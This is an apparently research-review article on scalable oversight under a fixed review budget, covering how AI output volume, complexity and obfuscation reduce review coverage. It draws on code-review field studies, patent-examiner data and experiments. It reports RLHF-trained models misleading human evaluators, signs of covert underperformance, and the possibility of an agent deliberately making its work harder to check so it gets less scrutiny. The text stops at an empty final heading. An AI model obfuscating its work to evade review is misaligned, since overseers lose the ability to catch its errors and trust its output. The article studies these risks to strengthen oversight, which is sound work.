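# Oversight on a fixed review budget when the overseen system can make its work costlier to check

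## What is a fixed review budget, and how can the reviewed party use it up?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker or slower overseer can judge the work of a more capable AI system. Two definitions of the problem are in use. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI models. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite both and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. *The 2026 Singapore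 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists techniques for scalable oversight, such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having several capable systems debate one another, but these mainly address the gap in ability between the overseer and the system.

### Coverage

Four quantities describe the shortage. The review budget, B, is the reviewer time, money or computation available for checking in a given period. Volume, V, is the number of items that the agent (the AI system under review) submits in that period. Verification load, L, is the amount of that time, money or computation needed to check one item to the required depth. Coverage is the share of the required checking that the budget allows. It equals B/(V × L), up to a maximum of 1.

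*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes limiting the flow of AI-assisted submissions to patent offices, courts and journals. It states the same relation as a constraint: review stays substantive only while V × L does not exceed the budget. Beyond that limit, either some items go unreviewed or reviewers check each one less thoroughly. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic follows from what the terms mean, but how sharply review declines beyond the limit is an empirical question.

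L needs the most care. A patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification counts as one item, and so does an application with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. L also covers more than reading. Naito divides it into triage (deciding whether a passage states a fact, an inference or an opinion, and so which standard applies), judgment by that standard, and response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), an economic model of scientific peer review, separates the depth of a review from the reviewer time it takes. A broader project can take more time even when the reviewer examines it less deeply. In this model the researcher chooses how broad the project is, so the party under review helps determine how much reviewer time is used.

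Suppose a software team has 50 reviewer hours a week, and an agent submits 100 code changes a week that each take 30 minutes to check properly. The team can check every change, so coverage is 100%. If either the number of changes or the time per check doubles, coverage falls to 50%. If both double, the team receives 200 changes that take an hour each, so a full review would need 200 hours and coverage falls to 25%.

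The team could spend its 50 hours fully checking 50 of the changes and let the other 150 through unread, or it could spend 15 minutes on each of the 200. Suppose one change in ten has a serious flaw and a full check always finds it. If the team fully checks 50 changes at random, it will find 5 of the 20 flaws on average.

The number of flaws the 15-minute checks find depends on how detection grows with time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who hand tasks to AI. In its model, early checking catches the most noticeable errors, while deeper checking requires costlier steps such as recomputing a result independently or consulting an expert. One of the paper's example cost functions is s + s²/2, where s is the intensity of checking, from 0 to 1. If the share of flaws found equals s, a quarter of the full cost allows an intensity of about 0.32, and the shallow checks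 find six or seven of the 20 flaws. If cost rose in proportion to s instead, they would find five, the same number as the other response.

The ranking reverses when flaws take longer to find. If a reviewer needs 40 minutes to find the flaw in a change, spending 15 minutes on every change finds nothing, while checking a quarter of the changes in full still finds five flaws. Shallow checking also misses the same kinds of flaw every week, whereas fully checking a random quarter gives every flaw a one-in-four chance of being found.

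Under either policy, the team can misread its own records. Before the doubling, reviewers caught all 10 flaws a week. If they fully check a quarter of the work, they now catch 5 a week, and 15 get through. A manager who counts only caught flaws sees the number halve and may well conclude that the agent has improved. Naito makes the general point that institutions observe and respond to only the errors that review detects.

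Teams probably drift into shallow checking more often than they choose it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can follow and repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex. This can happen unnoticed, long before reviewers miss any particular failure. They recommend a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the organisation slows the work, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. In the example, making unchecked changes wait would keep unreviewed code out of the product, but the queue would grow by 150 changes a week.

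### Volume, complexity and obfuscation

Work can take more effort to check in three ways: there is more of it (volume), each piece is larger or more intricate (complexity), or flaws are harder to find in work of the same length (obfuscation). Volume changes V, while complexity and obfuscation both change L.

| Change in the agent's work | V (changes a week) | L (minutes each) | Hours needed | Coverage with B = 50 hours |
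|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 50 | 100% |
| Volume doubles | 200 | 30 | 100 | 50% |
| Complexity doubles L | 100 | 60 | 100 | 50% |
| Volume and complexity both double | 200 | 60 | 200 | 25% |
| Obfuscation doubles L | 100 | 60, though the changes look like 30-minute ones | 100 | 50%, though the team's records show 100% |

Volume is the easiest to notice, because anyone can count submissions. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that if a researcher can produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and the supply of reviewers stays fixed, the checking available per manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models readers with limited attention, traces this worry to Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention.

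The evidence on complexity is more mixed. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' code changes with human solutions to the same problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They kept only the agents' successful changes and excluded tests, new files and non-Python code. For every model, more than 15% of the successful changes were over one and a half times as long as the human version, and the excess tended to grow with newer models. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), a study of changes submitted to working projects, found that Claude and Devin altered significantly more lines than human developers, and Copilot significantly fewer. Length is also only a proxy for L, since a long, repetitive change may take less effort to check than a short, subtle one.

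The clearest experiment on obfuscation comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Some programs came from a model before it was trained on a stand-in for human approval, and others came from the same model afterwards. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The share of incorrect programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The later model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so some of the effect comes from complexity rather than obfuscation.

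The experiment shows why obfuscation is the hardest of the three to see from inside an organisation. Timesheets record how long reviewers spent on a check, not how long the check needed, which is L. If changes come to need 60 minutes of checking and a team keeps spending 30, it will report full coverage with half the required checking undone.

Blocking one of these ways can shift the burden to another. Naito argues that submitters respond to limits on the number of submissions by making each one longer and more complex, and to limits on length by making the text denser. Language models make that kind of rewriting routine.

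### Why the bill rises

A higher bill does not reveal its own cause. Some tasks simply need long answers. A change that touches forty files may be as short as the job allows, and the study of working projects offers this as one possible reason why Claude's changes were the largest: developers may have been giving it the more complicated work. Such an explanation cannot cover the excess that Wang and colleagues measured, because there a human had solved the identical problem in less code. When they had two language models classify the reasons for the extra length, the commonest were wordy implementation, in around 60% of the longer changes, and work beyond what the task asked for, in 50 to 65%. (A change could have several.)

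Training can make a model's work harder to check without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards outputs that human raters, or a proxy for them, approve of. In a pilot, they saw that evaluators mostly tried a couple of simple tests on each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often on the programs it got wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

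The remaining cause is deliberate strategy, where an agent makes its work harder to check because it benefits from less thorough checking. There is little evidence so far that AI models do this. Current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. The behavior is better documented in people and firms. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) described how well-funded interest groups send US regulators large volumes of comments, memoranda and technical detail, all of which the law requires the agency to consider. Opponents with less money drop out because they can no longer afford to read the file. Wagner's definition of information capture also includes cases where the dominant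 parties are not trying to manipulate anything.

If fully checking an agent's work would take 200 hours and the review budget is 50 hours, coverage is 25%, whether the agent is diligent, badly trained or scheming. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the task is truly hard, the overseer has to find more budget, divide the task or accept the risk, and a cap on length would only damage the work.

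If training is the cause, developers can change what they reward. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) treats correctness and checkability as separate goals and trains a second model to translate a finished solution into a form a verifier can check. In its experiments, legibility improved on a qualitative measure with no loss of accuracy, but the experiments have not yet included human readers.

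A strategic agent can also plan around any fixed remedy. Wen and colleagues found one direct sign that tools for detecting errors with one cause do not carry over to errors with another. A probe (a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity) had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage on a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on errors produced by ordinary RLHF.

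### Models that take the cost of a check as given

Most formal work on allocating oversight treats L as a property of the task, which the reviewed party cannot change. Ye and Lyu (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a shared budget of human labels among prediction tasks according to each task's importance and difficulty and the price of a label. That is reasonable for business analytics, where a prediction task has no incentive to make itself harder to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* also takes the cost function as an input. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does expect human checking to fall behind AI output, but in its model the cost of a human check depends on how slowly feedback arrives and how much expertise people still have, not on anything the agent does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) acknowledges that it treats verification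 as exogenous although in practice "the agent may adapt to it", and leaves a full treatment for future work.

Policy has a similar gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that governance frameworks list what human overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision point.

The assumption matters most when it affects the choice of remedy. A rule that adjusts for the time each check takes will, other things equal, assign fewer checks to work that takes longer to check. If an agent can influence L, the rule rewards it with less scrutiny for making its work slower to check. Hiring more reviewers has a related weakness. If the software team quadruples its budget to 200 hours, coverage returns to 100%, but it falls back to 25% if the volume of changes and the minutes per change both double again.

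## Is AI already producing more than people can review?

At some software organisations, AI is already producing more than people can review. Studies from the second half of 2026 found that the number of code changes grew faster than the number of reviewers, while human review became rarer and less thorough. It is harder to establish how much harm the lost review does. Outside software, a preprint server and a patent office have reported surges of submissions, but there is weaker evidence that AI caused the surges or that they overwhelmed reviewers.

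### A company that ordered twice the output

The most detailed record comes from a single firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. It includes data on 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared codebase. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company set no limit on what developers could spend on AI coding tools.

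Developers reached the target in the tenth month. Total pull request volume rose further, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because the number of active developers also grew. The number of developers who reviewed pull requests rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The firm's spending on one tool, Claude Code, grew far faster than its pool of reviewers, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

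| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues count a review as substantive if it includes a human-written comment. The other human reviews were silent approvals, which stayed at around half of all pull requests throughout.

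Because volume tripled, people did more reviewing even though the percentages fell. If the shares apply to the whole volume, people looked at roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, as its share of the larger total rose from 11% to 32%.

Reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. The amount of careful reading per person stayed almost fixed. If hours per reviewer and minutes per check had both stayed constant, the share of pull requests with a substantive review would have fallen to 48% of its earlier level. It actually fell to 54%. The match is only suggestive because He and colleagues did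 not measure reviewers' hours. Each check also probably needed more time than before, since the typical pull request grew longer.

The company kept pace by having more changes bypass its human reviewers, who were no faster than before. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a substantive review took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay rose through 2025 and then fell because a growing share skipped the slow review queue. Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

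The data come from one enthusiastic adopter, and He and colleagues treat their estimate of its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. They also describe the review trends without making a causal claim. The company chose to build automated review in the same months that volume rose, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much human review was dropped because people had no time and how much because managers decided to drop it.

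### Was the lost review needed?

If reviewers had been catching serious flaws, dropping half of the substantive reviews should have let more of those flaws through. One sign of such flaws is a revert, a pull request that undoes an earlier one. But the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly as human review decreased.

One explanation is that the lost review had little effect. About half of all pull requests already received silent approval before the target, and the automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch. He and colleagues also looked for repair work. Within a week of merging, a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-authored was 5.3 percentage points more likely than others to be followed by a bug fix from the same author in the same repository, and 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature. The difference between these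 two increases is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that these authors were doing more work in general, rather than fixing more of their own mistakes in particular.

The other explanation is that the number of reverts, like any count of caught flaws, can stay low because people are catching fewer flaws. Before a change is reverted, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. A security hole that nobody has exploited produces no revert, and neither does a duplicate of an existing function.

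The same data do not rule out this second explanation. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones in AI-generated code. Reverts per developer also grew 1.4 times, although their share fell because everything else grew faster. Output rose most steeply in the last months of the data, so the changes that people reviewed least had the least time to cause problems. The researchers therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and note that reverts and quick fixes do not measure defects, incidents or long-term maintainability.

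Peer reviewers missed flaws that came to light only when someone searched for them. Naito cites a 2026 study by Russinovich and colleagues of papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences. About one in twenty contained at least two references that were probably invented. Counting retractions at the time would not have revealed the problem.

The flat revert rate is good evidence that there was no wave of obvious breakage, but it is weak evidence about slower or subtler problems. He and colleagues did not have the sample needed for a direct test. In that test, people would fully check a random sample of the changes that merged without human review and compare the flaws they found with those in changes that people did review.

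### Reviewers elsewhere

Review has also thinned in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues measured review in the public code repositories of 224 organisations that do AI research and development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Between the two periods, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%.

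The share of pull requests that received a formal human review barely moved. It held at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. Where they did detect it, the share was typically eight points lower, but that gap vanished when they gave each contributor equal weight. What fell was commentary. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code dropped to 36% of the 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. (Some of the others were probably AI-assisted as well, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Bodkin and colleagues found traces in 17% of pull requests by the end and call that a floor.)

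From these figures, the total amount of human comment seems to have stayed about level or risen slightly while the amount of code nearly tripled, much as the median reviewer at the company in He and colleagues' study kept commenting on three pull requests a month. The calculation is rough, because one figure is a median across contributors and the other pools all the changes. Comments per line may also have fallen because AI-written code is wordier or has fewer of the small style errors that used to attract remarks, rather than because reviewers took less care.

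People reviewed the heaviest submitters' changes least often. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of these accounts' changes. By 2026 the share had fallen below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout. The researchers defined this group by volume, not by signs of AI use, so the result concerns automation in general.

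For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Among respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder since, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%.

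These are recollections, and only 9% of the developers emailed responded, so those with the strongest complaints may be over-represented. But the answers were mixed, which makes general discontent a less likely explanation. Respondents reported no significant change in how often a pull request merged before they could give it the review they wanted to, and they said pull request authors ignored their comments less often than before. 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, which fits the idea that some of the lost line-by-line checking had become less necessary. However, they also said subtly incorrect code was more common, by 40% to 26%. One interviewee recalled that their team merged a change that fixed the problem at hand before noticing that it would also have altered how nearly all users viewed their mail.

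Review takes more effort partly because reviewers now do work that authors used to do themselves. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents' willingness to review an AI-authored change depended on whether its scope was limited, whether it came with project-specific reasons and evidence beyond the standard automated tests, and whether a person would answer questions and maintain the code after it merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the explaining and testing that the author did not, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said less common. A change of the same length can therefore take more work to check than it did when its author had written every line.

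Estimates so far suggest that each AI-written change takes only modestly more effort to review. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds did not rise, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for size, author and month. By these measures, effort per item has risen by at most about 20% while volume has doubled or tripled, so most of the drop in coverage comes from volume.

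### Do automated reviewers relieve the load?

He and colleagues' company responded to the shortage by also using AI for review. Within months of the June 2025 target, automated review covered more than human review did. Whether this reduces the remaining human reviewers' workload depends partly on contributors, because faster feedback may encourage them to submit more.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, tested this on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. In February 2025 GitHub released Copilot Reviewer, a tool that comments on pull requests and suggests revisions, while a human maintainer still decides what to merge. The researchers treated the release as a natural experiment. Using about 975,000 pull requests from 3,937 projects written mainly in Python, they compared 689 maintainers who began using the tool with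 others who had not yet done so, before and after each one started.

After adopting the tool, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests than the comparison group. Submissions from human accounts rose by about 8% and submissions from bots (accounts that submit changes automatically) by about 5%. Human submissions jumped in the first month, returned to their old level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while bot submissions kept climbing. The tool was also associated with faster handling of human work and slower handling of bot work. At any given moment, a human-authored pull request that Copilot had reviewed was 4% more likely to merge than one it had not reviewed, and a bot-authored one was 21% less likely. The advantage shrank as changes got longer.

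Xu and colleagues conclude that AI review makes reviewing more efficient but adds to the overall burden by encouraging more contributions. Their results better support the weaker claim that the tool did not reduce the number of pull requests reaching maintainers. GitHub set the release date, but each maintainer chose when to start using the tool. If maintainers turned it on during unusually busy months, the data would show the same peak around adoption and return to normal, even if the tool attracted no extra contributions. The steady rise in bot submissions is harder to explain that way, but maintainers who automate their reviewing may automate other chores at the same time. Most of the 119 bot accounts in the sample followed fixed rules, such as updating a dependency on schedule, and only 13 were AI agents.

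Counting pull requests may also overstate the extra reading. After adoption, each human-authored pull request added about 14% fewer lines and touched a third fewer files, so the total amount of human-written code to review may not have grown. In a further check that measured how heavily each maintainer used the tool, the estimated effect on human submissions was 0.216 with a standard error of 0.234, too imprecise to rule out zero.

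Newman and colleagues' survey gives independent reason to doubt that the tools solve the problem. About 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and most of these users said it improved the quality and speed of their work. Yet none of the four measures of AI use or exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up with volume. Respondents who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the first to turn to it.

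Automated reviews also give people more to check. At He and colleagues' company, bots wrote about half of all comments on pull requests. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89% of those who answered questions about AI-generated comments had checked whether such a comment was valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. A reviewer who skips this check saves time but relies on the tool's judgment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents. Those who struggled to review the agents' code took a similar shortcut, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

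An automated reviewer can raise the share of changes that get some review, but it restores coverage in the stricter sense only if its checks are as thorough as the organisation requires. None of these field studies tested whether they were. At He and colleagues' company, 84% of pull requests had an automated review, but those reviews can't be counted as replacements for the human reviews that disappeared.

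### Papers and patents

arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules three times in a year. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, its volunteer moderators were facing a surge of probably AI-generated review articles, many with little original insight. By July 2026, as CERN Courier (2026) reported, authors who submitted unchecked output from a language model risked a year's suspension. The threshold, in the words of arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that do not exist. Then came a limit on volume itself: two submissions per person per month. Naito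 traces it to a post on arXiv's own blog of 1 October 2026, *Fair moderation, equitable access, and AI*.

Rules like these show that the server's operators thought the inflow was too large, but not how large it was or how much of it AI produced. A study of more than two million preprints, which Kusumegi and colleagues conducted and Naito cites, provides better evidence on output. It found that authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. But AI does not account for all the strain, since the number of published articles was already growing faster than the number of active researchers before generative AI became widespread.

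Peer reviewers are also automating their work. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference from start to finish. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 submissions, and Xu and colleagues note that AI systems produced reviews for it within a day. Its organisers chose to use AI, but when an individual reviewer has a chatbot do the review, the editor may wrongly believe that a person read the paper.

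The surge at the Japan Patent Office was larger and much shorter. The office's preliminary monthly filing statistics, *特許出願等統計速報* (2026), show 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, 2.7 times the November figure of 30,507 and 168.9% more than in the previous December. In a later edition, the office revised the December count to 82,197 and reported 20,776 applications in January 2026 and 22,502 in February, both within 3% of the year before.

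Applications rose by about 51,500 from 2024 to 2025, and the increase from one December to the next accounts for about all of that growth. Naito reports that Nikkei xTECH, a Japanese trade publication, linked the spike to the use of AI to cut drafting costs. That may be right, but the office's totals don't show how applicants drafted their filings. If drafting tools were spreading gradually across many firms, one would expect filings to stay high in January. A one-month spike looks more like a few very large filers or a one-off event, though AI may still have made the drafting affordable.

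There is also no sign yet that the December spike in applications overwhelmed examiners. *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report For 2026* (Takahashi, 2026), a summary of the office's annual report, describes examination times as stable. This is weak reassurance, because an application in Japan is examined only after a separate request, which the applicant has three years to make. If most of December's applicants make that request, the work will reach examiners well after filings have returned to normal.

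### Who made the load grow

People's decisions explain much of the added volume. At the company in He and colleagues' study, an executive set a target for the number of merged pull requests but not for how thoroughly they were reviewed. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described pressure to merge three pull requests a week, and others described coworkers who submitted an agent's work without reading it and expected reviewers to catch the problems. Researchers also decide how many papers to post, and patent applicants decide how many applications to file. In each case, the person who submits the work gains from submitting more, while someone else spends the time checking it.

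None of these studies establishes that an AI model made review harder on purpose, and their records could hardly have shown it. The logs in He and colleagues' study do not record which model a developer was using, and the patent and preprint figures count submissions by people and firms. To detect a deliberate strategy, researchers would need to give the same agent the same tasks, vary how closely it expects reviewers to look, and measure whether its work becomes harder to check.

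## How well do people check work when time is short?

When reviewers have less time for each item, they search less and approve more. The strongest evidence comes from US patent examiners, whose hours per application fall each time they are promoted. Experiments with AI output show that a clearer display can speed up checking without helping people catch more errors, and that ordinary model training can make wrong answers harder to reject. Other training methods can make answers easier to check, but so far they have reduced accuracy somewhat or have not been tested on human readers.

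### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examination allows a cleaner test of the effect of time than the software company's records did. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on an application, based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the hours fall from 19.7 to 10.2 between the same grades.

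In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that reached a final outcome between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's work at different grades, so differences in temperament between examiners do not affect the comparison. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better applications.

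Examiners granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points more after adjustment for years of experience. They also appeared to search less at higher grades. The share of the earlier patents and publications cited in each granted patent that examiners had found themselves fell by 2 to 5 points; the average was 55%. Obviousness rejections, which average 45% of all rejections, fell by about 5 points as a share of the total. These rejections take the most time because the examiner has to find one document that covers part of the invention and then others that cover the rest.

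To judge the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions with US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, both foreign offices approved 44% of these inventions. The rate was 7 points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted at GS-7. Since the extra patents lowered the average, they must have been worse than average, though this does not prove that they were invalid.

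Promotion cuts examiners' review time, but the last two promotions also let them sign off some or all of their decisions alone, so they might have become more lenient because nobody was checking them. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Within each grade, grant rates eventually drifted down again. Examiners' grant rates were over 5 percentage points lower in their ninth year or later at GS-14 than when they first reached that grade. This pattern fits examiners who learn to work within their allotted time and then have it cut at the next promotion. Looser supervision would explain the pattern only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually tightened up again. Frakes and Wasserman still allow that some informal relaxation of supervision may have contributed.

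Refusals fell proportionally less than the hours did. The estimates without the experience adjustment imply that about 46% of applications would end without a patent if every examiner had GS-7 hours, compared with about 28% at GS-14 hours. That is a fall of two-fifths for a cut in time of nearly half, and the adjusted estimates imply a smaller fall. Refusals therefore drop less steeply as time is cut than in the example where a reviewer needs 40 minutes to find anything at all. Even so, Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving every examiner GS-7 hours would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

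The errors lean towards approval because the law requires an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejection to grant the patent, and an approval needs almost no written justification. Code review often has a similar imbalance, since a reviewer can approve with a click but has to explain an objection in writing. If reviewers instead had to justify each approval, a shortage of time might lead to wrongful rejections or a longer queue.

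Naito treats the patent result as one instance of a general limit on the number of items times the effort needed to check each one. The result is evidence of what happens when examiners have less time for the same work, but it does not show what happens when applicants make the work slower to check. Examiners would be vulnerable to that, because the hours schedule gives an unusually long application no more time than a short one in the same field.

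### A clearer record of the agent's work

A better display might help reviewers make better use of the time they have. AI agents usually produce a trace, a record of their plans, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and runs code.

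In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in a one-hour session. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

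The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with linked evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others, so part of its advantage may have come from the extra time. Each format was also tested on a different set of tasks, and some sets may have been easier. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a plan is sensible, but this does not show that the agent carried out each step correctly.

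For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the checklist to the full trace and highlighted the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

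| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when a participant caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

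The small gain in accuracy, from 73% to 77%, came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants missed the same number of wrong answers as before and felt surer about them. All of these results are tentative because there were so few participants. Only the rise in misplaced confidence had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and it barely did.

Two features of the experiment probably affected the result. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the results for the two displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use. The researchers also wrote the checklist by hand to match the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. This is realistic, because an automatic summary would often have little other information to use,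 but it means a reviewer who relies on the summary is partly relying on the agent. An organisation that saw its reviewers become faster and more confident might cut the time for each check, even though they were catching no more errors.

### Training on approval

Training, unlike a display, can change the agent's work itself. Wen and colleagues tested training for human approval on reading comprehension as well as programming. For the reading experiment, they recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, helped by the model's written argument for the answer it chose. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so nobody could read one closely in that time.

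The team trained the model with two rewards. One came from a scoring model that imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task. The other came from general preferences expressed by users of a public chatbot comparison site. Neither made the model noticeably better at the questions, but the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

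The raters whose judgments shaped the first reward had no time limit, so a developer cannot assume that patient raters during training will produce a model that is safe for hurried readers afterwards. Before training, the model had often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible, which removed the errors a quick reader would have spotted.

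Readers with enough time could still have found the right answers, since the benchmark's labels came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. The experiment does not show how much time would have been enough, because evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, and nobody tested six or twelve. The models were also small by present standards, at seven billion parameters each, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

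### Training for checkability

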